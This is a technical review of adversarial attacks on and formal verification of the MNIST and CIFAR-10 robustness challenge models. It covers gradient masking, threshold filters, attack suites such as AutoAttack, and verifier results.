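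| Attack | Uses gradients | Computations or queries, MNIST / CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | yes | 1 / 1 | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run | yes | 100 / 20 | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| SignHunter | estimates their signs | 5,000 / 5,000 | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| Auto-PGD, nine target classes | yes | 900 / 900 | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| PGD with restarts | yes | 5,000 / 200 | 89.62% | 45.21% |
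| Square Attack, one run | no | 5,000 / 5,000 | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| Square Attack, 50 runs | no | 1,000,000 / – | 88.25% | not reported |
| Tuned PGD | yes | 1,800,000 / 180,000 | 88.21% | 44.51% |

### CIFAR-10: the gradients were informative

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 53.10% with 5,000 random changes, only slightly below the 55.55% that FGSM reached with a single gradient computation. Auto-PGD broke 882 more images than Square Attack with fewer than a fifth as many evaluations of the network. More queries would have helped Square Attack, but on MNIST it broke only 31 more images with 200 times as many.

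Both attacks used 5,000 queries, but SignHunter did almost six points better than Square Attack on this model. This fits the same explanation, since SignHunter tries to recover the gradient's signs and Square Attack does not. Different groups ran the two attacks, so the comparison needs some caution. Andriushchenko and colleagues found Square Attack more efficient than SignHunter on undefended ImageNet networks.

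Square Attack, which uses no gradients, should beat gradient attacks on a network with misleading gradients. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, which includes ℓ∞ attacks on 28 CIFAR-10 models, it beat all the gradient attacks on just one model. That model's defense makes the classifier's output jump abruptly, so gradients are of little use. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 32.34%. On the challenge model, Square Attack did not beat the gradient attacks.

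### MNIST: random squares beat 50 restarts

On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack broke 106 more images with 5,000 queries than PGD did with 5,000 gradient computations, each of which takes more computation than a query. This is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and 50 restarts did not remove it. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because when Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated a single-run attack ten times on 1,000 MNIST images, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

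Square Attack also broke nearly every image that the gradient attacks broke. Croce and Hein ran it alongside two versions of Auto-PGD and the boundary attack FAB, and those three together broke only six images that Square Attack missed.

Croce and Hein found that this pattern extends beyond the challenge model. They tested nine MNIST models from different defense papers, and Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack on each one. Something about robust MNIST networks seems to make gradients less useful, and the weights of the challenge models suggest a cause.

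### Three filters that act as thresholds

Mądry and colleagues examined the weights of the public and secret MNIST models, which are small enough to inspect directly. In the first layer, only three of the 32 filters were active, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. An ordinary filter combines the pixels in a small window. With only one non-zero weight, it multiplies one pixel by a constant, so its output is a brighter or darker copy of the image. The network then adds a constant, called the bias, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result for a pixel with value x is

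ReLU(αx − β),

where α is the filter's weight and −β its bias. The output stays at zero until x passes the threshold β/α, and then rises in proportion.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives the secret model's thresholds as approximately 0.3 for the first two filters and 0.7 for the third, and its weights α as approximately 0.6, 1.34 and 0.86. The lower threshold equals the perturbation limit used in training. An attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which is just too little to produce any output. The attacker can lower an ink pixel from 1 to no lower than 0.7, which still leaves a clear signal in two of the filters.

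| Original pixel | Range under attack | First filter | Second filter | Third filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey edge, 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.09 |
| Ink, 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0 to 0.26 |

The attacker can thus weaken ink and switch grey pixels on or off, but cannot create a signal in the black background. This removes most of the advantage of adding up many small changes. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can shift the score of a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.1 by up to 23.5. Suppose 600 of the pixels are black and the classifier first subtracts 0.3 from every pixel and sets negative results to zero. Only the other 184 pixels can then affect the score, so the shift is at most about 5.5.

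Training on PGD examples produced these thresholds in both models, although the two started from different random weights. The later layers also differed from those of a standard model. The second layer's weights were sparser and covered a wider range, and only its connections to the three active filters mattered. In the output layer, both models relied heavily on class biases, which are constants added to each digit's score regardless of the image. The two sets of biases were very similar.

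Galloway and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, examined the same weights and also concluded that the whole first layer only scales and thresholds the image. This concerned them, and they used it to design an attack that needs no gradients and changes pixels by a constant amount. However, some of their tests changed pixels by more than 0.3.

### Why photographs offer no such shortcut

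A threshold protects every pixel whose value is more than ε away from it. This works on MNIST because nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1, and because digits are still recognizable to people and networks in black and white. Adversarial training therefore lowered the MNIST model's ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

The colour values in a photograph are spread over the range from 0 to 255, and small differences between them carry information. Suppose the edge of an airplane's wing is a step from 100 to 110. With ε = 8, an attacker can change these values to 108 and 102, which reverses the step. A single threshold at 128 would protect most pixels but also erase the wing's edge, since both values lie below it.

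More thresholds would preserve more shades, but an attacker can push any pixel within 8 of a threshold across it. Once the thresholds are 16 apart, that includes every pixel. A CIFAR-10 network cannot discard the perturbation in its first layer and has to learn features that survive it. This helps explain why the CIFAR-10 model lost more accuracy on unmodified images than the MNIST model and still failed on more than half of the attacked images, even though its perturbation limit was only about a tenth as large.

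### How far the MNIST gradients misled attackers

A ReLU is flat below a threshold, so its gradient there is zero. All three filters of the secret model are flat below 0.3, so PGD never changes a black pixel. This does not weaken the attack, because changing a black pixel within the challenge's limit would not affect the output.

Grey pixels are a more likely cause of PGD's failures. A pixel with value 0.5 can end anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and a random start puts it below 0.3 one time in six. Its gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves it there for the rest of the run, even if raising it to 0.8 would fool the network. Another restart will probably place the pixel higher. Square Attack avoids this problem because it can move the pixel from 0.2 to 0.8 in one step and check the result. Nobody seems to have measured how many of PGD's failures happen this way, but it would explain why restarts helped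 so much on MNIST and why Square Attack did even better.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that the group's defense suffers from obfuscated gradients. They trained a network adversarially on a two-dimensional artificial dataset and plotted its gradients. On the data, the gradients were small but pointed in the right direction. Just off the data, they curved to run alongside it. PGD with a random start begins off the data, so such gradients could misdirect it. But the plot shows a toy problem, and the CIFAR-10 results do not fit a general claim that adversarial training obfuscates gradients.

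Tramèr and Boneh came to a narrower conclusion. They saw gradient masking in the MNIST model when they measured perturbations in other ways, but gradient attacks appeared to be optimal under the ℓ∞ limit that the model had trained against. They argued from this contrast that the model's gradients are not merely too small, since small gradients should hinder every gradient attack. Square Attack's later results require a correction to "optimal", because gradient attacks could reach the best known accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit only with a great deal of computation.

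Thresholds may not be the whole explanation either. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tested an ℓ∞-trained MNIST model that had similar filters and resisted gradient attacks much better than gradient-free attacks. But the number of such filters did not consistently predict masking, and some models with more of them did better against gradient-free attacks.

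The MNIST challenge model's gradients were unreliable for finding adversarial examples, and a single PGD run overstated the model's accuracy under attack by more than four points. Still, the gradients did not prevent PGD from finding a large number of adversarial examples when it had enough computation. If they had, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have reduced accuracy much further than PGD did, but the two results differed by four images. Both attacks could still have missed the same examples, since random search can also fail.

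The model's robustness inside the box was therefore largely real, but it depended on thresholds fitted to that box. If an attacker is allowed to raise a black pixel to 0.4, the first two filters respond with 0.06 and 0.13, which can't be predicted from the gradient at the original image because that gradient is zero.

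## Attacks outside the challenge's perturbation limit

Mądry and colleagues trained networks at the challenge's limits, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with 100-step PGD at a range of limits up to 0.4 and 30, respectively. At lower limits, accuracy was at least as high as at the training value. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3, which the group attributes to the threshold filters. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined smoothly as the limit rose, both below and above 8.

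Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the trained MNIST model from the challenge's project page and recorded the smallest change that caused an error on each image. At a limit of 0.3, the model classified 88% of the images correctly. The median of these changes was 0.34, so raising the limit by 0.04 per pixel increased the error rate from 12% to 50%.

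Sharma and Chen (2017) found that training at a larger limit did not help. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, they retrained the MNIST network at ten limits from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy under the PGD attack used in training was 91.14% at a limit of 0.3 but only 11.35% at 0.4, where it was the same without an attack. Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones, so the network trained at 0.4 had almost certainly learned to answer "1" every time. Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest limit at which the method worked. But their training runs may have failed, because a later group that included Florian Tramèr trained MNIST networks with PGD at limits up to 0.4 and found that robustness kept rising with the limit.

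### A few large changes instead of many small ones

An attacker can also ignore the limit per pixel and instead keep a total small, such as the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Within the challenge's limit, this sum can reach 0.3 × 784, or about 235. Turning 30 black pixels white gives an ℓ1 distance of only 30 but exceeds the challenge's limit on each of those pixels.

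In October 2017, as the black-box contest on MNIST was ending, Sharma and Chen tested such changes with the elastic-net attack (EAD). For an original image x₀, EAD looks for an image x that minimizes

c · f(x) + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂².

The term f(x) decreases as the wrong class's lead over the others grows, until that lead reaches a chosen margin κ. The other two terms are the ℓ1 distance and the squared ℓ2 distance, which is the sum of squared pixel changes. The squared term barely penalizes very small changes, so on its own it leaves many pixels slightly altered. The ℓ1 term penalizes every unit of change equally, which pushes the less useful changes to exactly zero. With β = 0, EAD becomes Carlini and Wagner's original search for the smallest ℓ2 change.

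In this transfer attack, Sharma and Chen built the examples on three undefended networks with the challenge architecture and tried them on the defended model, using 1,000 test images. The table gives results for attacks that aimed for any wrong digit, with distances averaged over the successful examples.

| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
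| PGD, limit 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

At κ = 30, EAD fooled the model on 94.5% of the images with about a seventh of the total change the challenge allowed. The best transfer attack on the official leaderboard had left the secret model with 92.76% accuracy. When the attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong digit, EAD succeeded on up to 98.5% of images and PGD on 68.5%.

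Sharma and Chen complained that the contest's rule greatly weakened attacks designed for other distances and constrained the attacker unrealistically. They argued that a large change to a few pixels may be hard to notice, while PGD's noise is already visible at the MNIST limit of 0.3. Their evidence for the claim about visibility is thin because they compared sample pictures without asking anyone to rate them. The EAD pictures also came from the κ = 10 setting, which succeeded on 39.9% of images, while the PGD pictures came from an attack that succeeded on 99.9%.

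The MIT group could answer that its 2017 paper covered only ℓ∞ attacks and left broader notions of similarity to future research. That is a fair defense of the contest, whose rules were explicit. It is less convincing for the paper, because the group promised in the abstract a guarantee "that would protect against any adversary" and also reported a favorable result for a second distance, ℓ2.

### PGD's false reassurance at ℓ2 distances

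An ℓ2 limit and the challenge's limit allow very different images. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, which the challenge allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. Turning two black pixels white breaks the challenge's limit but gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1.4.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with ℓ2 limits against the MNIST network and reported that the network kept "quite good accuracy" even at a limit of 4.5. They noted that changes this large could confuse a person, and they took the result as a sign of robustness. But it resembles one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues later listed, since an attack should succeed when its limit is much larger.

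Schott and colleagues ran the same kind of attack and the Boundary Attack, a decision-based method that uses no gradients. Each entry in the table gives the median size of the smallest change that caused an error, followed by the accuracy at a fixed limit of 1.5 for ℓ2 distances and 12 for the number of changed pixels.

| Attack | Measure | Undefended network | Challenge model |
|---|---|---|---|
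| PGD | ℓ2 distance | 1.1 / 13% | 4.8 / 88% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 distance | 1.2 / 21% | 1.4 / 37% |
| Best of all ℓ2 attacks | ℓ2 distance | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% |
| Random black and white pixels | pixels changed | 44 / 91% | 13.5 / 56% |
| Pointwise Attack | pixels changed | 9 / 19% | 4 / 0% |

PGD and the Boundary Attack gave nearly the same median distance on the undefended network, but PGD overestimated the median distance on the challenge model by a factor of more than three. The challenge model's gradients were therefore far less reliable for PGD when perturbations were measured by ℓ2 distance than within the challenge's perturbation limit.

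Schott and colleagues concluded that the challenge model was as easy to fool with ℓ2 changes as an undefended network. Their figures show a small advantage for the challenge model, which had 35% accuracy compared with the undefended network's 8%. But adversarial training made the model easier to fool when attacks were measured only by the number of pixels changed. The Pointwise Attack adds random black and white pixels until the model makes an error, then restores as many as it can while the error remains. It needed a median of four changed pixels on the challenge model and nine on the undefended network. Even without the second step, fooling the challenge model took less than a third as many random pixels as fooling the undefended network.

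The MIT group withdrew its ℓ2 claim when it revised the paper. The group credits Schott's group and a 2018 paper by Bai Li and colleagues with showing that PGD overestimates the model's ℓ2 robustness. The MIT group then ran a decision-based attack of 2,000 steps and found the model "significantly more brittle" than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than a standard network. It attributes PGD's overestimate to the threshold filters, which it says hide the gradient. The first version of the conclusion described the MNIST networks as accurate against a wide range of powerful adversaries, and the revision narrowed this to ℓ∞ adversaries.

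### Images that contain no digit

Schott and colleagues also ran an attack that started from random noise instead of a digit image, with no limit on distance. They followed the gradient to raise the probability of one chosen digit to at least 90%. For both the challenge model and the undefended network, this produced images that a person would not recognize as any digit.

This failure differs from the others because a noise image has no correct answer, yet the model must choose one of ten digits. The model's mistake is to choose with high confidence. Adversarial training did not correct this, which is unsurprising because every training image was within 0.3 per pixel of a real digit.

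Schott and colleagues avoided the problem with a classifier that learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and compares how well each one fits an image. If none fits, the classifier spreads its confidence over all ten classes. Its smallest adversarial examples often looked to people like something between two digits, whereas those for the challenge model had clearly visible changes that made little sense.

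### Changing the digit while the model keeps its answer

The attacks so far exploit a model that changes its answer when it should not, but an attacker can also exploit a model that fails to change its answer when the digit itself changes. This is possible within the limit of 0.3, for example by drawing a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 7.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, automated this idea for MNIST:

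1. Choose a test image and a different digit that it could plausibly become.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of that digit to find the version closest to the test image.
3. Move every pixel of the test image towards that version, by at most 0.3.

The method uses no information about the model under attack. Its success depends on how people read the altered digits, so the group showed altered and unaltered digits to 40 evaluators. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

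In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the same five researchers later extended the study to a perturbation limit of 0.4 and to 50 images that one of them altered by hand in a pixel editor.

| Limit | How the images were made | Images that changed digit for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatically | 21% |
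| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The 21% figure may be somewhat too high. The 2019 paper has the same figure in a table, but according to its text, only 14 of 100 images met the 70% rule. The table may count every image for which the most common answer was a new digit.

The researchers then showed the successful images to several models, including one they attribute to the MIT group's method with a limit of 0.3. That model gave the new, human-chosen digit for none of the automatic examples made at 0.3, while an undefended network did so for 33%, or about seven of 21 images. This comparison alone is weak, particularly because the undefended network in the 2019 paper also scored 0%. Tramèr and colleagues provided a better test by training a series of networks with PGD at limits from 0 to 0.4. As the training limit rose, the networks agreed with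 people less often on the altered digits.

### When a robust answer is the wrong one

A model is robust in the challenge's sense if it keeps the original label throughout the box around an image. If some point in that box looks like a different digit to people, a robust model misclassifies it.

Even a classifier that agreed with people on every image would lose points on the MNIST challenge. If an attacker changed a digit into another one, the classifier would answer with the new digit, and the scoring script would count an error because it compares answers with the original label. If 21% of test images can change digit within the limit, this classifier could score at most 79%, below the 88.00% that the best attack left the challenge model. With the stricter count of 14%, the ceiling would be 86%. Both estimates come from 100 images and could be off by several points, but they suggest that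 part of the challenge model's score comes from keeping the original label when the digit has changed. If the model's true robust accuracy were 88% and 21% of images could change digit, it would do this on at least 9% of the images.

A proof of robustness does not help with this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST model whose designers had proved that it gives at least 87% of test images their original label under any change within a limit of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images, the model matched the original label 96% of the time but the human answers only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it matched the human answers 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the right answer.

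Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial task to explain why such a model does well on ordinary test digits. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. The first feature is +0.5 or −0.5 and defines the class. The second is +1 or −1 and matches the class in nearly every example in the dataset, but only by coincidence. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can turn a first feature of 0.5 into −0.49, but can lower a second feature of 1 only to 0.01. Training for robustness at that limit therefore favours the second feature and ignores the one that defines the class. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 could be a feature of the second kind. It does not define the digit 8, but it predicts it fairly well in the dataset and withstands changes of 0.4.

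Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the attack used in training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on altered digits, but those trained at large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network.

The CIFAR-10 challenge is probably less affected because its limit is only 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 and 32 altered what people saw in CIFAR-10 photographs.

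### Choosing a different limit

A contest with one fixed limit measures accuracy at only one perturbation size, and the choice of size can change which model looks better. At a limit of 0.3, Schott and colleagues measured 88% accuracy for the challenge model and 77% for a version of their own classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. At 0.35, their classifier would have been much more accurate than the challenge model. The median size of the smallest change that caused a misclassification was 0.44 for their classifier and 0.34 for the challenge model. They preferred to report this median because it does not depend on a chosen limit, although it still depends on how distance is measured.

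No single perturbation limit suits every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs. A limit small enough to preserve the digit in every image excludes many harmless changes to images that are harder to turn into another digit. A larger limit requires a classifier to keep the original label on some images even after the digit has changed.

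A better measure of distance could in principle remove this conflict, but it would have to place every image of a digit closer to other images of that digit than to any image of a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had it could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, without a neural network.

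## How much further accuracy could fall: attack suites and formal verification

Within the challenge's own limits, the best attacks reduced accuracy to 88.00% on MNIST and 44.00% on CIFAR-10. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true values may be lower. Researchers can look for the remaining errors by running several attacks on the same model, or try to prove that the images still classified correctly have no adversarial examples.

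### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Until then, anyone testing a defense had to choose an attack's step size and loss, and a poor choice could make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack fixes these settings in advance and runs four attacks on every model:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
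- Auto-PGD on a new loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which searches for the nearest misclassified image, also with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Auto-PGD's main change to PGD is the step size. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few steps. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box, and makes them smaller when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

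- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. At the first check, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised it.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

After each halving, the search returns to the best point so far. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.

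Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without this carry-over. Each attack had five restarts of 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss. On the MNIST challenge model, the PGD versions reduced accuracy to between 90.29% and 91.97%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 89.40%. Auto-PGD's result was slightly better than that of the organizers' PGD attack with 50 restarts, with a tenth of the gradient computations. On CIFAR-10, the PGD versions reduced accuracy to between 44.81% and 46.46%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 44.56%.

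### A loss that ignores scale

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 does not change its answers, but it flattens the cross-entropy loss. The CW loss does not flatten but still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide the lead of the correct class by another difference between scores:

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

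DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", where logits are the network's raw scores. If the correct class scores 12 and the next two classes score 10 and 4, the loss is −(12 − 10)/(12 − 4) = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input. The version that aims for a chosen wrong class uses a slightly different denominator.

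On one CIFAR-10 network whose gradients had vanished in this way, accuracy under Auto-PGD fell from 79.67% with cross-entropy to 41.16% with the new loss and nine target classes. The challenge models do not have this problem, so large scores do not explain why they withstood earlier attacks. With five restarts and no target class, the new loss left 46.03% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 challenge model, compared with 44.56% for cross-entropy. On the MNIST model, the figures were 89.75% and 89.40%.

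### AutoAttack and the last records

The table compares AutoAttack with the best results from other attacks on the two challenge models.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss, nine targets | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB, nine targets | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 88.50% | 44.04% |
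| Best other attack | 88.00% | 44.00% |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack came within one image of MultiTargeted and four images of PGD with Output Diversified Initialization (ODI). AutoAttack needs at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, whereas MultiTargeted used up to 180,000 gradient steps. The three groups used different starting points, targets and step sizes but reached almost the same accuracy. However, all three attacks relied mainly on gradients, so they could all have missed the same adversarial examples.

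On MNIST, AutoAttack fooled the model on 50 fewer images than the Guided Local Attack that topped the leaderboard in 2021. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have overstated the model's accuracy by at least half a percentage point.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every error. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, showed that other combinations of attacks can do better. Their program builds a suite one attack at a time, each time choosing the attack and number of steps that bring the largest improvement per added step. They ran these suites on 45 defenses from the public leaderboard RobustBench and beat the best known attack result on 29.

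### How a proof works

A network with ReLU units is made of linear pieces, so a verification program, or verifier, can describe it exactly with linear inequalities and a set of yes-or-no choices. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this approach. Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then satisfies

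y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

These inequalities force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal x when a is 1. The verifier passes the inequalities for the whole network to a general-purpose solver, which searches the box for a point where a wrong class has the highest score. The solver either finds such a point, which is an adversarial example, or proves that there is none.

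A ReLU needs no choice if its input stays positive or stays negative throughout the box. If k ReLUs remain undecided, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations to check. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with k.

Bound propagation is faster because it uses only a range for each unit, computed layer by layer as in Interval Attacks. It then finds the lowest lead these ranges allow for the correct class. The image is safe if that lead is positive, and may still be safe if it is negative, because the ranges may be too wide.

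A small example shows how this happens. A pixel x can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and feeds two identical units, each with output ReLU(x − 0.5). The correct class leads by 0.04 plus the first output minus the second. The outputs always cancel, so the lead is always 0.04 and the image is safe. Three methods give different answers:

1. Interval arithmetic finds that each output lies between 0 and 0.1 but ignores the connection between them. Its lowest lead is 0.04 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.06, which proves nothing.
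2. Linear bounds keep track of x. They allow each output to be anything from ReLU(x − 0.5) up to (x − 0.4)/2. At x = 0.5 this range is 0 to 0.05, so the lowest lead is −0.01, which is closer but still no proof.
3. Splitting treats x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 as separate cases. In the lower case both outputs are 0, and in the upper case both equal x − 0.5. The lead is exactly 0.04 in both cases, which proves that the image is safe.

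Modern verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. They first compute bounds for the whole box and split an undecided ReLU only if those bounds do not settle the question. Such a verifier would eventually reach an answer for every image, but in practice it has a time limit, and any image it has not settled by then remains unresolved.

### Exact results on small networks

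In 2017, exact verification was possible only for very small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used it to test the MIT group's training method on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units. They trained one copy normally and another on adversarial examples. For each of ten test digits, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that produced each of the nine wrong answers.

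Each search began with an adversarial example from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and a solver called Reluplex checked whether a closer one existed. Repeating this check narrowed the range of possible distances until the smallest change was known to within 0.001. Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the normal network and 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one. It finished 35 of the searches on both networks.

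In those 35 cases, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result, because no closer adversarial example exists. But in seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the smallest change, by an average of 12.8%.

The study also measured how close the attack came to the exact optimum. In the same 35 cases, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 on the normal network and 0.180 on the adversarially trained one. The exact search found changes about 12% and 11% smaller, so adversarial training had not made the attack noticeably less accurate. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the MIT group's conjecture about gradient-based attacks.

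Some individual cases fit the conjecture less well. The smallest change was often 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found, because the gradient had first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Random steps before the attack did not help much. A small step in the right direction did, but an attacker would need to know that direction already, so restarts may repeatedly miss the same example.

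These results provide little evidence about how robust the challenge model is. The average smallest change was 0.165, so the small network would fail in many of these cases at the challenge's limit of 0.3. The 35 cases are also not a random sample, since they include only searches that Reluplex could finish.

### How many errors PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues verified larger networks and covered the full MNIST test set. One network had two layers of 200 units and was trained on PGD examples. With perturbations limited to 0.1, PGD caused errors on 9.03% of the images. The exact figure was 9.74%, so PGD had missed 71 of 974 vulnerable images. For a PGD-trained convolutional network, PGD caused errors on 4.10% of images. The solver could only narrow the true figure to between 4.21% and 7.21%, because it ran out of time on 3% of the images.

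A limit of 0.1 is only a third of the challenge's limit, and PGD missed more at larger limits. The table shows this for networks that shared one architecture and were trained to minimize a bound on the worst-case loss, instead of training on PGD examples. The errors include images that the networks misclassified without an attack.

| Limit | Errors found by PGD | Exact errors | Share missed by PGD |
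|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD missed most often when the nearest adversarial example lay just inside the limit. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that such examples are harder to reach because fewer starting points lead to them. They also point out that training could in principle push adversarial examples towards the limit, which would make a network look more robust under PGD than it is.

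The MNIST challenge model may have many such images. Schott's group found that its error rate rises steeply just above the limit of 0.3, so many adversarial examples lie just outside the box. Others probably lie just inside it, where a single PGD run is least reliable. This would help explain why restarts exposed so many more errors on MNIST.

### Proofs at the challenge's limits

A few PGD-trained convolutional networks have become standard tests for verifiers and are the closest available comparison with the challenge models. They come from *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), which introduced a verifier with tighter but slower bounds than linear programming. Later verifiers, including *Beta-CROWN* (2021) and the one in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025),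 combine bound propagation with splitting the problem into branches. The 2025 verifier also uses results from one branch to rule out combinations in others.

| Small PGD-trained network | Limit | Verifier | Proven robust | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | linear programming, 2020 | 0.2% | 80.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | semidefinite, 2020 | 43.4% | 80.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | cutting planes, 2025 | 75.5% | 76.5% |
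| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | semidefinite, 2020 | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Beta-CROWN, 2021 | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | cutting planes, 2025 | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | semidefinite, 2020 | 18.0% | 30.6% |

The figures come from different samples of test images, some as small as 100, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend on MNIST is clear. In 2020, verifiers could prove one network robust on less than half of the images. By 2025, they could prove the same network robust on almost all the images that attacks had failed to break. Most of the earlier gap between proofs and attacks came from weak proofs, as attacks had already found nearly all the errors. Two variants of the 2025 verifier proved the network robust on 76.5% of the sample and left no image undecided.

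The CIFAR-10 results are less informative about the challenge, because the gap between attacks and proofs closed at a limit of 2, a quarter of the challenge's. At the challenge's limit of 8, the 2020 verifier left a gap of 12.6 points on a network that classified only 46.9% of unaltered images correctly. The gap also depends on network size. On a larger CIFAR-10 network from the same set of tests, the 2025 verifier proved 54.5% of images robust, while 65.0% were still classified correctly under attack.

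Nobody appears to have published a verification of either challenge model, so their robust accuracy has no guaranteed lower bound above zero. The survey *SoK* (2020) estimates that exact verifiers can handle about 10,000 units and six layers in networks not trained for verification. The CIFAR-10 challenge model is far larger than that.

Current tools may be able to verify the MNIST challenge model. If its convolutions preserve the image size, it has 38,656 ReLU units, but only three of the 32 filters in its first layer are active, which reduces the number that matter to about 16,000. Black pixels cannot activate these filters within the perturbation limit, so many units need no splitting. Sparse weights can also make proofs easier. When Tjeng and colleagues set most of the smallest weights in another MNIST network to zero, the share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from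 16% to 3%.

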